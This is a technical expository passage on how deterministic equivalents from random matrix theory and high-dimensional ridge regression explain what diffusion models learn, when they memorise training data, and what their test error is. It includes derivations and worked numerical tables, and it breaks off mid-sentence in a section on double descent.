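# Deterministic equivalents and high-dimensional regression theory in the analysis of diffusion models and other learned generators

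## Learning a generator as a series of regression problems

A diffusion model generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. During training, the model receives real examples with noise added to them and fits a function that estimates the clean example from the noisy one. Fitting a function to pairs of inputs and targets is called regression. For simple models, statisticians can calculate the error of a regression almost exactly when the number of examples and the number of coordinates in each are both large. Their main tool is the deterministic equivalent, a fixed matrix that replaces a random one when calculating certain averages. The same formulas predict what a simple diffusion model learns from a finite training set, when it copies that set, and how closely two models trained on different data agree.

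*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces diffusion models along three lines of work. The first runs from Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2015) to the denoising model of Ho and colleagues (2020). The second leads to the score-based network of Song and Ermon (2019). The third starts with normalizing flows, which turn noise into data through an invertible transformation, and leads to flow matching (2022), which learns a velocity field that carries noise to data. Ho and colleagues and Song and Ermon both train a network to undo added Gaussian noise, and the quantities their two networks learn differ only by a rescaling.

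### Adding noise and taking it away

Let x be a training example with d coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. Draw a vector z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and form

u = x + σz,

where σ is the noise level. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, use this convention, with σ running from 0.002 up to 80 for images whose own standard deviation is about 0.5. At the top of that range almost nothing of the image survives. Write p(u; σ) for the probability density of the noised examples at level σ. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(u; σ), is the score, a vector at each point u that points towards regions where noised data are denser.

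Generation runs the noising backwards. The sampler draws a vector of pure noise at the highest level and then follows the differential equation

du/dσ = −σ ∇ log p(u; σ)

from large σ down to zero. If u has the density p(·; σ) at one noise level, this equation gives it the right density at every other level, so at σ = 0 it is a draw from the data distribution. The only randomness is in the starting vector. The function from starting vector to finished example is the sampling map. Other samplers inject fresh noise at each step and, with the true score, arrive at the same distribution.

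Much of the theoretical literature shrinks the example while adding the noise. George, Veiga and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, write

x_t = a_t x + √h_t z, with a_t = e^(−t) and h_t = 1 − e^(−2t).

Here t is a diffusion time that runs from 0 (clean data) towards infinity (pure noise). Since a_t² + h_t = 1, data with variance 1 keep that variance throughout. Dividing by a_t turns this convention into the first one:

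x_t / a_t = x + (√h_t / a_t) z, so σ = √h_t / a_t = √(e^(2t) − 1).

In the other direction, a_t = 1/√(1 + σ²). For example, noise level σ = 1 corresponds to t ≈ 0.35, a_t ≈ 0.71 and h_t = 0.5. The score at x_t in the second convention equals the score at x_t / a_t in the first, divided by a_t. Karras and colleagues show that all such schedules give the same differential equation up to a rescaling of time and space, so a result proved in either convention carries over to the other.

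### The score as the answer to a least-squares problem

The sampler needs the score, and nobody knows the density p of real images. A classical identity gets round this. Suppose someone hands over a noised vector u and asks for the estimate of x with the smallest expected squared error. The best answer is the conditional mean of x given u, and the function D(u; σ) that returns it is the ideal denoiser. Tweedie's formula connects it to the score:

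D(u; σ) = u + σ² ∇ log p(u; σ).

The proof starts from the density p(u; σ), which is an average, over clean examples x, of Gaussian densities centred at x. Differentiating one of those Gaussians with respect to u multiplies it by (x − u)/σ². Dividing the averaged gradient by p therefore gives an average of (x − u)/σ² weighted by the probability of each x given u. This average equals (D(u; σ) − u)/σ². In the second convention, the formula is a_t E[x | x_t] = x_t + h_t ∇ log P_t(x_t), where P_t is the density of x_t.

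For example, if x is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, then u has variance 1 + σ², its score is −u/(1 + σ²), and the ideal denoiser returns u/(1 + σ²). At σ = 1, the best guess of x is u/2.

Learning the score thus reduces to learning a denoiser, for which training pairs cost nothing: take an example, add noise, and ask for the example back. The loss at noise level σ is

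L(D; σ) = E ‖D(x + σz; σ) − x‖²,

with the expectation over both the data and the noise. This is denoising score matching (DSM), which Vincent introduced in 2011. Lai and colleagues give the theorem behind it. The squared distance between a candidate score and the true one, which no one can compute, differs from the DSM loss (in its score form) by a constant that does not depend on the candidate. Minimising one minimises the other. George and colleagues fit a score function s directly, and their loss becomes the average of ‖√h_t s(t, x_t) + z‖², so the regression target is the noise with its sign reversed.

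Each noise level σ has its own such regression. In practice, a single network takes σ as an extra input and is trained on all levels together by minimizing a weighted sum of their losses. Solvable models mostly fit a separate function at each level. This is a significant simplification, but it leaves the target at each level unchanged.

Small regression errors guarantee a good generator. George and colleagues cite a bound showing that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and generated distributions (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is at most a multiple of the squared score error summed over all noise levels. The guarantee is less useful when the errors are not small. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that the errors are usually not small when there are as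 many coordinates as examples. One then has to work out the generated distribution itself.

### Why exact minimisation returns the training set

In practice there are n training examples x_1, …, x_n, and the expectation over data becomes an average over them. Suppose the noise average remains exact and the minimisation runs over all functions, with no limit on their complexity. Karras and colleagues derive the minimiser. The noised training set has a density made of n equal Gaussian bumps, one around each example. Because D may take any value at any point, one can minimise separately at each u. There the loss is a sum of terms ‖D(u) − x_i‖², each multiplied by the height of the i-th bump at u, and setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted mean:

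D̂(u; σ) = ∑ w_i(u) x_i, with w_i(u) = exp(−‖u − x_i‖² / 2σ²) / ∑_j exp(−‖u − x_j‖² / 2σ²).

By Tweedie's formula, the corresponding score is (D̂(u; σ) − u)/σ². This is the empirical score, which would be the true score at noise level σ if the data distribution were uniform over the n training examples.

With just two training examples on a line, at −1 and +1, the formula reduces to D̂(u; σ) = tanh(u/σ²). At u = 0.2, which is slightly nearer to +1, the denoiser returns 0.05 when σ = 2, close to the mean of the training set. It returns 0.66 when σ = 0.5 and 0.9999 when σ = 0.2. As the noise falls, the ratio of a nearer example's weight to a farther one's grows without limit, until the output depends only on the closest example, as *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (2026) notes in its review of earlier derivations.

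When the sampler uses this denoiser, its differential equation is du/dσ = (u − D̂)/σ. Once D̂ has settled on one training example x_k, the difference u − x_k shrinks in proportion to σ and vanishes at σ = 0. Every run therefore ends on a training example, so a generator trained perfectly on this loss only reproduces randomly chosen training images.

Trained diffusion models do generate new images, so they do not reach the exact minimiser. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues state that any generalisation must come from the gap between the learned function and the function that minimises the loss. This gap could arise because the model is too small to represent the empirical score, because a penalty constrains it, or because training stops early. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports image models whose training and validation losses fall together at first and separate when copying begins.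 The gap also depends on m, the number of noise draws per example. A real training run replaces the exact noise average with a finite number of noised copies, so the loss constrains the function only at those nm points.

In ordinary regression, the targets contain random error, and a flexible model does harm by fitting it. High-dimensional denoising has little such error, because distinct training examples lie so far apart that a noised copy almost always identifies the example it came from. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove, for their class of data, that the remaining uncertainty is exponentially small in d. A model that fits the training targets perfectly therefore learns the wrong function, even though it fits almost no noise.

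Overfitting means that the training loss is far below the loss on fresh data, while memorisation means that the model generates near-copies of training examples. George and colleagues instead use "memorisation" for a learned score that is close to the empirical score rather than the true one. Their usage describes the learned function, and only indirectly the generated images.

### Ridge regression and the linear denoiser

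The simplest way to keep a model from reaching the empirical score is to allow it only linear functions. Ridge regression is the standard procedure for fitting these. Given inputs x_i and numerical targets y_i, it chooses the coefficient vector β that minimises

(1/n) ∑ (y_i − βᵀx_i)² + λ‖β‖²,

where the penalty λ, the ridge, discourages large coefficients. For data with mean zero the solution is

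β̂ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ (1/n) ∑ x_i y_i, with Σ̂ = (1/n) ∑ x_i x_iᵀ.

The sample covariance Σ̂ estimates the population covariance Σ from n examples. The fit depends on the particular inputs sampled through the resolvent, (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹. The training error is the average squared error on the n examples used for the fit. The goal is a low test error, which is the expected squared error on a new example.

A linear denoiser is a ridge regression in disguise. Let D(u) = Wu for a matrix W, and average the loss for one example over its noise:

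E ‖W(x_i + σz) − x_i‖² = ‖Wx_i − x_i‖² + σ²‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The noise has turned into a penalty with λ = σ². The minimiser is W = Σ̂(Σ̂ + σ²I)⁻¹, which is the denoiser that Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, analyse, with the sample mean put back in. It depends on the training set only through the mean and the covariance. So the question of what a linear diffusion model learns from n examples becomes a question about Σ̂ and how far it strays from Σ.

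### When the sample size is comparable to the dimension

The textbook answer to that question holds d fixed and lets n grow. Every entry of Σ̂ then converges to the matching entry of Σ, so the two matrices become interchangeable and training and test error converge. This approximation works well when n is far larger than d, but image datasets are rarely that large. Wang and colleagues train networks on 30,000 face images with d = 3,072, which gives a ratio γ = d/n of about 0.1. They also compute denoisers from 1,000 images, where γ is about 3.1.

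The clearest case is isotropic data, for which Σ is the identity matrix and every true eigenvalue (the variance of the data along a principal direction) equals 1. The eigenvalues of Σ̂ nevertheless spread over the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* illustrates this consequence of the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 100 examples per coordinate (γ = 0.01), the interval is 0.81 to 1.21. With ten it is 0.47 to 1.73, and with one it is 0 to 4. When n is only a quarter of d, three quarters of the sample eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n examples span at most n directions, and the rest lie between 1 and 9.

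Each entry of Σ̂ has only a small error, but these errors add up along certain directions. At n = d = 3,000, a typical off-diagonal entry is about 0.02 when the true value is 0, and Σ̂ has about nine million entries.

The linear denoiser inherits this distortion. For isotropic data at σ² = 0.1, the correct denoiser multiplies u by 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 in every direction. The denoiser fitted at n = d multiplies by 0.98 along the top sample direction and by nearly 0 along the bottom one, although these directions arise only from sampling noise. Regression with no ridge does worse because it divides by the sample eigenvalues. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) shows that the ridge error involves 1/(eigenvalue + λ), which stays bounded for fixed λ > 0, whereas the ridgeless error involves 1/eigenvalue, so a few tiny eigenvalues can dominate it.

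A theory for this situation has to let d grow with n. In the proportional limit, both go to infinity while γ = d/n stays fixed, and if the model has a width p, it grows in proportion too. The eigenvalue distribution of Σ̂ then converges to a fixed, non-random one by the Marchenko–Pastur theorem, which *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) applies to ridge regression. The textbook setting is the limit where γ tends to 0, and *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension* (2016) shows that the Marchenko–Pastur law's effect on the ridge error fades there.

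Some statisticians find the limit unnatural. *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) objects that a real data distribution stays fixed as one collects more samples, whereas in this limit it changes with n. It also objects that real data often have most of their variance in a few directions, which the standard assumptions handle badly. In practice, one can answer the first objection by computing γ from the actual n and d and using the limit as an approximation for that single pair. The second is more serious for images, whose covariance is very far from isotropic.

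Test errors can be calculated because the randomness in Σ̂ has a predictable effect on them. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, distinguish a large random matrix, which does not converge as a whole, from suitable scalars computed from it, which do. For isotropic data at n = d, the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ stays near 4 however large the sample, so Σ̂ never approaches the identity. But the average of its eigenvalues tends to 1, the average of their squares tends to 1 + γ = 2, and a fresh dataset of the same size gives nearly the same two values. Test errors are averages of this kind, and the sampling error in Σ̂ affects them, on average, much as a larger ridge would.

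## Deterministic equivalents of random matrices

A deterministic equivalent makes the comparison with a larger ridge precise by pairing a random matrix built from Σ̂ with a fixed matrix built from Σ.

### What the relation asserts

Let A be a random d × d matrix and B a non-random one, with one such pair for each size d. The notation A ≃ B means that

(1/d) Tr[C(A − B)] → 0

for every sequence of non-random matrices C whose operator norm (the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector) stays below a constant as n and d grow in proportion. Wang and colleagues add a version for vectors, uᵀ(A − B)v → 0, for all non-random u and v of bounded length. Since A is random, the convergence holds in probability or almost surely, depending on the theorem.

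With C = I, the trace version gives the average eigenvalue of A. It gives no information about uᵀAv for a single pair of vectors, because the factor 1/d sends that contribution to zero whatever its value. The vector version is therefore needed to predict what a linear denoiser does to one input along one direction. If u and v are coordinate vectors, the vector version also covers any single entry of A chosen in advance, but neither version bounds all d² entries at once.

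The relation also does not imply that A − B is a small matrix. The linear denoiser A = Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ is again an example. For isotropic data with n = d and λ = 0.1, its eigenvalues run from 0 to 0.98, and the formula below gives its equivalent as B = 0.73I, so the operator norm of A − B stays near 0.73 however large d becomes. The equivalence still holds because a unit vector u chosen independently of the data has a small component along each of many sample eigenvectors, and uᵀAu averages over all their eigenvalues. If u is instead the top eigenvector of Σ̂, it depends on the data, and uᵀAu is 0.98 rather than 0.73.

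### The effective ridge

For ridge regression the relation is

Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹,

where the effective ridge κ is the positive solution of

κ − λ = κ · df₁(κ)/n, with df₁(κ) = Tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹].

An equivalent way to write the equation is κ = λ/(1 − df₁(κ)/n). Since λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ = I − Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, the resolvent has an equivalent too:

(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

df₁ is the first of two degrees of freedom. An eigenvalue s of Σ contributes s/(s + κ) to it, which is close to 1 if s is much larger than κ and close to 0 if s is much smaller. The second, df₂(κ) = Tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²], sums the squares of these fractions and so cuts off small eigenvalues more sharply. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describe κ as a resolution, because the fit captures directions with variance well above κ and misses those well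 below it. The ratio κ/λ depends on df₁/n, the fit's degrees of freedom as a fraction of the sample size. If df₁ is 73% of n, the penalty grows from λ to κ by a factor of 1/0.27, or about 3.7.

For isotropic data df₁(κ) = d/(1 + κ), and the equation becomes a quadratic:

κ² + (1 − λ − γ)κ − λ = 0.

At λ = 0.1 and n = d, this gives κ ≈ 0.370. At n = 10d, κ ≈ 0.110, so the finite sample raises the penalty by only about 10%. At n = d/4, κ ≈ 3.13, about thirty times λ.

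Real data are not isotropic, and this lowers κ. Suppose n = d, λ = 0.1 and the average eigenvalue is 1, as before, but a tenth of the eigenvalues equal 9.1 and the rest equal 0.1. Then κ ≈ 0.174. Each direction with eigenvalue 9.1 contributes 0.98 to df₁ and each with eigenvalue 0.1 contributes 0.36, so df₁ is 0.43d, compared with 0.73d in the isotropic case. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (Bach, 2023) shows that the isotropic formula with the same average eigenvalue always gives an upper bound on κ.

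Bach also shows that κ is close to λ + Tr(Σ)/n for large λ. As λ falls to zero, κ also goes to zero if n > d, roughly as λ/(1 − d/n). If d > n, κ instead approaches the positive value at which df₁(κ) = n, which is γ − 1 for isotropic data. Regression with no ridge penalty therefore still behaves, on average, as if it had one when d > n, and Bach calls this extra penalty "self-induced".

We can estimate κ from the training inputs alone, without knowing Σ, by replacing df₁(κ) in κ = λ/(1 − df₁(κ)/n) with its sample counterpart Tr[Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]. The estimate converges to κ in the proportional limit.

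### Deriving the equation by removing one sample

The standard proof compares the resolvent with the one obtained after deleting a single example. Bach follows this argument, which goes back to Silverstein (1995). It assumes x_i = Σ^(1/2) z_i, where the coordinates of z_i are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and light (sub-Gaussian) tails, but need not be Gaussian.

**Separating one example.** Write R = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, and let R₋ᵢ be the same matrix with the term x_i x_iᵀ/n left out of Σ̂. The two differ by a rank-one change inside the inverse. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse after such a change:

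(M + vvᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − M⁻¹vvᵀM⁻¹/(1 + vᵀM⁻¹v).

Setting v = x_i/√n and multiplying by x_i gives

R x_i = R₋ᵢ x_i/(1 + q_i), with q_i = x_iᵀR₋ᵢx_i/n.

Since Σ̂ is the average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, it follows exactly that

Σ̂R = (1/n) ∑ x_i x_iᵀR₋ᵢ/(1 + q_i).

**First use of concentration.** This rewriting helps because x_i and R₋ᵢ are independent. For a matrix M that is fixed, or random but independent of x, the Hanson–Wright inequality bounds the gap between the quadratic form xᵀMx and its mean Tr(ΣM). The gap is of order √d, while the trace is typically of order d. For example, for isotropic Gaussian data with d = 3,000 and M = I, xᵀx has mean 3,000 and standard deviation 77. So every q_i is close to Tr(ΣR₋ᵢ)/n. Restoring the deleted example changes Tr(ΣR₋ᵢ) by at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by λ, which is negligible after division by n. All the q_i are therefore close to the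 same value, q = Tr(ΣR)/n.

**Second use of concentration.** Multiply Σ̂R by a fixed matrix C and take the trace. The i-th term contains x_iᵀR₋ᵢCx_i, another quadratic form with an independent matrix in the middle, and its mean is Tr(ΣR₋ᵢC). Hence

Σ̂R ≃ ΣR/(1 + q).

**Solving for R.** The left side equals I − λR. Collecting the terms in R gives

R ≃ (Σ/(1 + q) + λI)⁻¹ = (1 + q)(Σ + λ(1 + q)I)⁻¹.

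Setting κ = λ(1 + q) turns this into the equivalent for the resolvent.

**Closing the equation.** Replacing R with its equivalent in the definition of q gives q = (κ/λ)df₁(κ)/n. Since κ − λ = λq, it follows that κ − λ = κ·df₁(κ)/n. For λ > 0, this equation has exactly one positive solution κ. To see this, rewrite it as λ = κ(1 − df₁(κ)/n). Because df₁ decreases with κ, the right side increases wherever it is positive.

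For real data, the assumption most likely to fail is that xᵀMx concentrates. Doubling the contrast of an image (after subtracting the mean image) doubles x and multiplies xᵀMx by four. In a dataset that mixes low-contrast and high-contrast images, the q_i therefore do not share one value, and the derivation fails at the first step that uses concentration.

### Products of two resolvents

A test error is an average of squares, so it contains the resolvent twice. Squaring the resolvent's deterministic equivalent gives the wrong answer. In the table, the data are isotropic, λ = 0.1, and s runs over the eigenvalues of Σ̂.

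| | n = 10d | n = d | n = d/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective ridge κ | 0.110 | 0.370 | 3.13 |
| Average of s/(s + λ) | 0.901 | 0.730 | 0.242 |
| Average of its square | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.234 |
| Square of the equivalent | 0.812 | 0.533 | 0.059 |

At n = d, the normalised trace of the squared matrix is 0.616, while that of the squared deterministic equivalent is 0.533. The difference, 0.083, is the variance of s/(s + λ) across the sample eigenvalues s. The equivalent is a multiple of the identity, so its eigenvalues are all equal and its square omits this variance. At n = 10d the difference is below 0.001. At n = d/4 the squared equivalent is too small by a factor of four, because three quarters of the sample eigenvalues are zero and s/(s + λ) is near 1 for the rest.

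The correct formula is the two-point equivalent. Write G = (Σ + κI)⁻¹, and let B be any fixed matrix between the two resolvents. Then

R B R ≃ (κ/λ)² [ G B G + GΣG · Tr(BGΣG)/(n − df₂(κ)) ].

For the products in the table, the matching formula is

Σ̂R B RΣ̂ ≃ ΣG B GΣ + κ² GΣG · Tr(BGΣG)/(n − df₂(κ)).

With B = Σ = I and n = d, the first term has normalised trace 0.533 and the second 0.083.

The extra term exists because both resolvents contain the same examples. In Bach's proof, each resolvent equals its equivalent plus a sum of n small fluctuations, one per example. These average out in a single resolvent, but in a product, each example's fluctuation in one factor is multiplied by its fluctuation in the other, and the sum of the resulting squares does not vanish.

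The denominator n − df₂ comes from a feedback, which is easiest to see by differentiation. Replace the penalty λI by λI + tB for a small number t. The leave-one-out argument still works and gives

(Σ̂ + λI + tB)⁻¹ ≃ (Σ/(1 + q) + λI + tB)⁻¹,

where q now depends on t. The derivative of the left side at t = 0 is −RBR. On the right, t acts directly through tB, which produces the term GBG, and also indirectly by changing q. Let r = Tr(ΣRBR)/n be the rate at which q falls as t grows. Differentiating both sides gives

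R B R ≃ (κ/λ)² GBG + r · GΣG.

But r itself contains RBR. Multiplying this relation by Σ, taking the trace and dividing by n yields

r = (κ/λ)² Tr(BGΣG)/n + r · df₂(κ)/n,

and solving for r puts n − df₂ in the denominator. (Differentiating a limit needs a justification of its own, which *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* supplies for ridge regression.)

Differentiating λ = κ(1 − df₁(κ)/n) gives dκ/dλ = n/(n − df₂(κ)), so the same factor measures how strongly the effective ridge κ depends on the nominal ridge λ. In the isotropic example with λ = 0.1, this slope is 1.09 at n = 10d and 2.14 at n = d. As λ falls to zero at n = d, df₂ approaches n and the slope diverges. Ridge regression errors grow for the same reason when n − df₂ is small.

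Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* that a product of resolvents requires the two-point formula only if the matrices in the product do not commute. Any function of Σ̂ alone commutes with Σ̂, so the averages of squares in the table can also be obtained by differentiating the one-point formula with respect to λ. The error on new data requires the two-point formula because it places Σ between two resolvents of Σ̂, and Σ and Σ̂ generally do not commute.

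Their main result allows the two resolvents to have different ridges, λ and λ′. The formula has the same structure, with n − Tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻¹(Σ + κ′I)⁻¹] in the denominator. They needed this to follow stochastic gradient descent over time, where the two resolvents appear at separate frequencies. Linear denoisers at two noise levels σ and σ′ likewise have ridges σ² and σ′², and a full sampling map adds fractional powers of Σ̂.

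### Where the formulas come from

The Marchenko–Pastur law dates from 1967, and Silverstein (1995) proved almost-sure convergence of the eigenvalue distribution for a general Σ. Wang and colleagues credit these two papers with the equation for κ. But an eigenvalue distribution determines only traces of functions of Σ̂. Atanasov and colleagues call an equivalence weak if it equates two such traces, and strong if it equates the traces of the two matrices multiplied by any common bounded test matrix. The strong form is the useful one for regression, because the target singles out particular directions.

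The two-point formula is more recent. Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk derived it in 2021 for Gaussian data. Bach obtained the same expression for independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, and Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues extended it to two ridges and to other kinds of noise in the covariance.

Several other methods lead to the same equation for κ, and the literature on diffusion models uses most of them. The shortest is free probability. The sample covariance of Gaussian data factors as Σ̂ = Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance of isotropic data. When these matrices are large, W is "free" of Σ, which roughly means its eigenvectors point in random directions relative to those of Σ. Each large random matrix has a function called its S-transform, and the S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms. Atanasov and colleagues show that κ equals λ times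 the S-transform of W, which is 1/(1 − df₁/n). Changing the source of noise, for example from a finite sample to a random projection, changes only this factor.

Atanasov and colleagues prove the product rule with diagrams in their 2025 paper. They expand the resolvent as an infinite series in the random matrix, average each term, and draw an arc between factors that are paired in the average. Terms with crossing arcs vanish as the matrix grows, and the rest sum to a closed expression. For two resolvents with B between them, some terms have arcs that pass over B. These sum to the term with n − df₂, and the terms without such arcs sum to GBG.

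Expressions with several random matrices call for linear pencils, also known as linearizations. The idea is to write a complicated expression as one block of the inverse of a larger matrix whose entries are linear in the random ones. If X is the n × d matrix with the training examples as rows, the resolvent (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ is the upper left block of the inverse of

[ λI  Xᵀ/√n ]
[ X/√n  −I ].

The larger matrix contains X but no product of X with itself, so its covariances are simple. The deterministic equivalent of its inverse solves a fixed-point equation called the Dyson equation. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, prove that this equation has a unique solution when the blocks are correlated, and use it to derive the test error of a random-feature model. The equivalence requires bounded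 norms, a Gaussian source of randomness, and stability of the equation under small perturbations. They note that no simple test for stability is known, so each new problem needs its own stability proof.

Physicists often reach the same formulas by the replica method. They need to average the logarithm of an integral over all possible coefficient vectors, which is hard to do directly. Instead, they average the k-th power of the integral for whole numbers k, which amounts to k copies of the model sharing one dataset, and then extend the result to k → 0. No general theorem justifies this extension, so a replica result is strictly a conjecture until someone proves it another way. The method has been reliable for ridge regression. Atanasov and colleagues recover the known replica formulas from the S-transform in a few lines, so for this problem the choice of method is mostly a matter of convenience.

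### Error bounds at finite sample size

The limit theorems do not give the size of the error at a particular n and d. *Dimension free ridge regression* illustrates the difficulty with the example of n = 1,000 and d = 50. A statistician could treat d as fixed, as growing in proportion to n, or as something in between, such as growing like n^(2/3). The formula for κ does not depend on this choice, because it contains only n, λ and the eigenvalues of Σ.

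In that paper, Cheng and Montanari prove that the resulting predictions hold at finite n for any dimension, including infinite d, as long as the total variance Tr(Σ) is finite. Their bounds are multiplicative: the true quantity lies within a factor 1 ± Δ of the prediction, for an explicit small Δ. Earlier finite-sample results had additive error bounds, which are uninformative when the regression's own error is smaller than the bound. According to the summary in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024), Δ is, up to logarithmic factors, of order n^(−1/2) for the bias (the part of the test error due to the target) and 1/n for the variance (the part due to random errors in the training targets).

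The theorem requires the inputs to satisfy the Hanson–Wright inequality and the target to depend mainly on the high-variance directions. Misiakiewicz and Saeed relax both requirements for kernel regression, which is ridge regression on a possibly infinite list of nonlinear features of the input. Many such features have heavy tails and violate the inequality, so the proof splits the list. The leading features still concentrate well enough for a version of the earlier argument to apply. The remaining features do not concentrate well individually, but their joint contribution to the n × n matrix of similarities between examples is close to a fixed diagonal matrix, so it acts like an additional ridge penalty.

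They also compared the formula with experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits, d = 784). They estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images, then fitted three kernels without a ridge on training sets of 2 to 20,000 images. The test errors closely match the predictions. This is better evidence that the formula works for image data than the theorem is, since nobody has checked the theorem's conditions for MNIST. However, the prediction used more images than any of the regressions, so it explains the errors but doesn't reduce the data needed to forecast them.

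*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) proves a bound of the same multiplicative kind for models with p random features. The relative error is of order n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2), again up to logarithms. The result settles a conjecture that Simon and colleagues had reached by non-rigorous arguments. But the full bound contains the term (log n)^(7/2)/√n, which is about 20 at n = 30,000 and falls below 1 only at around two billion examples, so even with every constant set to 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at the size of a typical image dataset.

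Simulations suggest that the actual errors are far smaller. Bach tested formulas built from the one-point and two-point equivalents with n = 200 and d = 400, using inputs whose underlying coordinates took only the values ±1. The formulas closely matched the average over 40 datasets. From runs at n = 10, 100 and 1,000, Bach conjectures that the deviation from the limit is of order 1/√n for a single dataset and of order 1/n for an average over many datasets.

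## Ridge regression when samples and dimension grow together

The two-point equivalent gives the test error of ridge regression in closed form. Suppose the targets follow a linear rule with random errors,

y_i = wᵀx_i + ε_i,

where w is a fixed coefficient vector. The errors ε_i, known as label noise, are independent of the inputs and of each other, with mean zero and variance τ². The test error of the fitted vector β̂ is then

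E(y − β̂ᵀx)² = (w − β̂)ᵀΣ(w − β̂) + τ².

No method can predict the noise in a new target, so the test error cannot fall below τ². The rest is the excess error.

### Deriving the test error

Write R = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ and G = (Σ + κI)⁻¹ as before. Inserting the targets into the ridge solution, and using I − RΣ̂ = λR, gives

w − β̂ = λRw − R (1/n) ∑ x_i ε_i.

Averaging over the label noise removes the cross term and leaves

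excess error = λ² wᵀRΣRw + (τ²/n) Tr[ΣRΣ̂R].

The target enters through RΣR, which is the two-point formula with B = Σ. In that case Tr(BGΣG) is df₂, both terms of the formula are multiples of GΣG, and they add up to

λ² wᵀRΣRw ≈ κ² wᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w / (1 − df₂/n).

For the noise, Atanasov and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only the one-point formula. The matrix RΣ̂R is the derivative of λR with respect to λ, so Tr[ΣRΣ̂R] is the derivative of λTr(ΣR), which is close to κ·df₁(κ). The equation for κ says that κ·df₁ = n(κ − λ), and the derivative of the right side is n(dκ/dλ − 1). Since dκ/dλ = 1/(1 − df₂/n), the noise contributes τ²(df₂/n)/(1 − df₂/n). Adding the τ² of the new target gives

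test error ≈ [κ² wᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w + τ²] / (1 − df₂/n).

The first term in the numerator is the error from shrinkage. In a direction where the data have variance s, the fit recovers on average a fraction s/(s + κ) of the true coefficient. The denominator amplifies this error and the label noise by the same factor, 1/(1 − df₂/n).

Bach compares this with the classical calculation, which tests the model on its own training inputs with fresh label noise. Testing on new inputs instead replaces Σ̂ with Σ and the ridge λ with the larger κ, and multiplies the resulting error by 1/(1 − df₂/n).

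Authors divide the excess error into bias and variance in two ways. Bach holds the training inputs fixed and averages only over label noise, so the bias is the whole contribution of w, including the amplifying factor. Atanasov and colleagues average over the inputs as well. Their bias is the shrinkage error alone, and their variance is

[κ² wᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w + τ²] · (df₂/n)/(1 − df₂/n).

By this definition, regression without label noise still has variance, because different training inputs lead to different fits. In that case, df₂/n is the fraction of the error that comes from the choice of training inputs.

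### A worked example

For isotropic data with n = d, |w|² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the shrinkage error is κ²/(1 + κ)² and df₂/n is 1/(1 + κ)².

| λ | κ | Shrinkage error | Amplifying factor | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 16.3 | 4.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.009 | 5.52 | 1.43 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.073 | 2.14 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.640 | 0.152 | 1.59 | 0.64 | 0.098 |
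| 1 | 1.618 | 0.382 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.283 |

At λ = 0.1 the test error is 2.14 × (0.073 + 0.25) ≈ 0.69. A model that always predicts zero has a test error of 1.25, which is lower than the error at the two smallest values of λ in the table.

The best ridge penalty balances shrinkage against amplification. For isotropic data, setting the derivative of the test error to zero gives λ = γτ²/|w|², which is 0.25 here, with a test error of 0.64. Below that value, amplification raises the test error more than weaker shrinkage lowers it. At n = d and small λ, κ is close to √λ and 1 − df₂/n is close to 2√λ, so the test error diverges like τ²/(2√λ) as λ goes to zero, while the training error falls to zero.

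At λ = 0.1 the excess error is 0.44, of which 0.07 is bias and 0.37 is variance, as Atanasov and colleagues define them. The mean squared difference between the predictions of two models fitted to independent training sets is therefore 0.74. Averaging the predictions of several such models leaves κ and the bias unchanged and divides the variance by the number of models.

### Ridgeless regression and double descent

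With no ridge, the formula behaves differently on the two sides of n = d. If n > d, then κ goes to zero and df₂ goes to d. The shrinkage error disappears and

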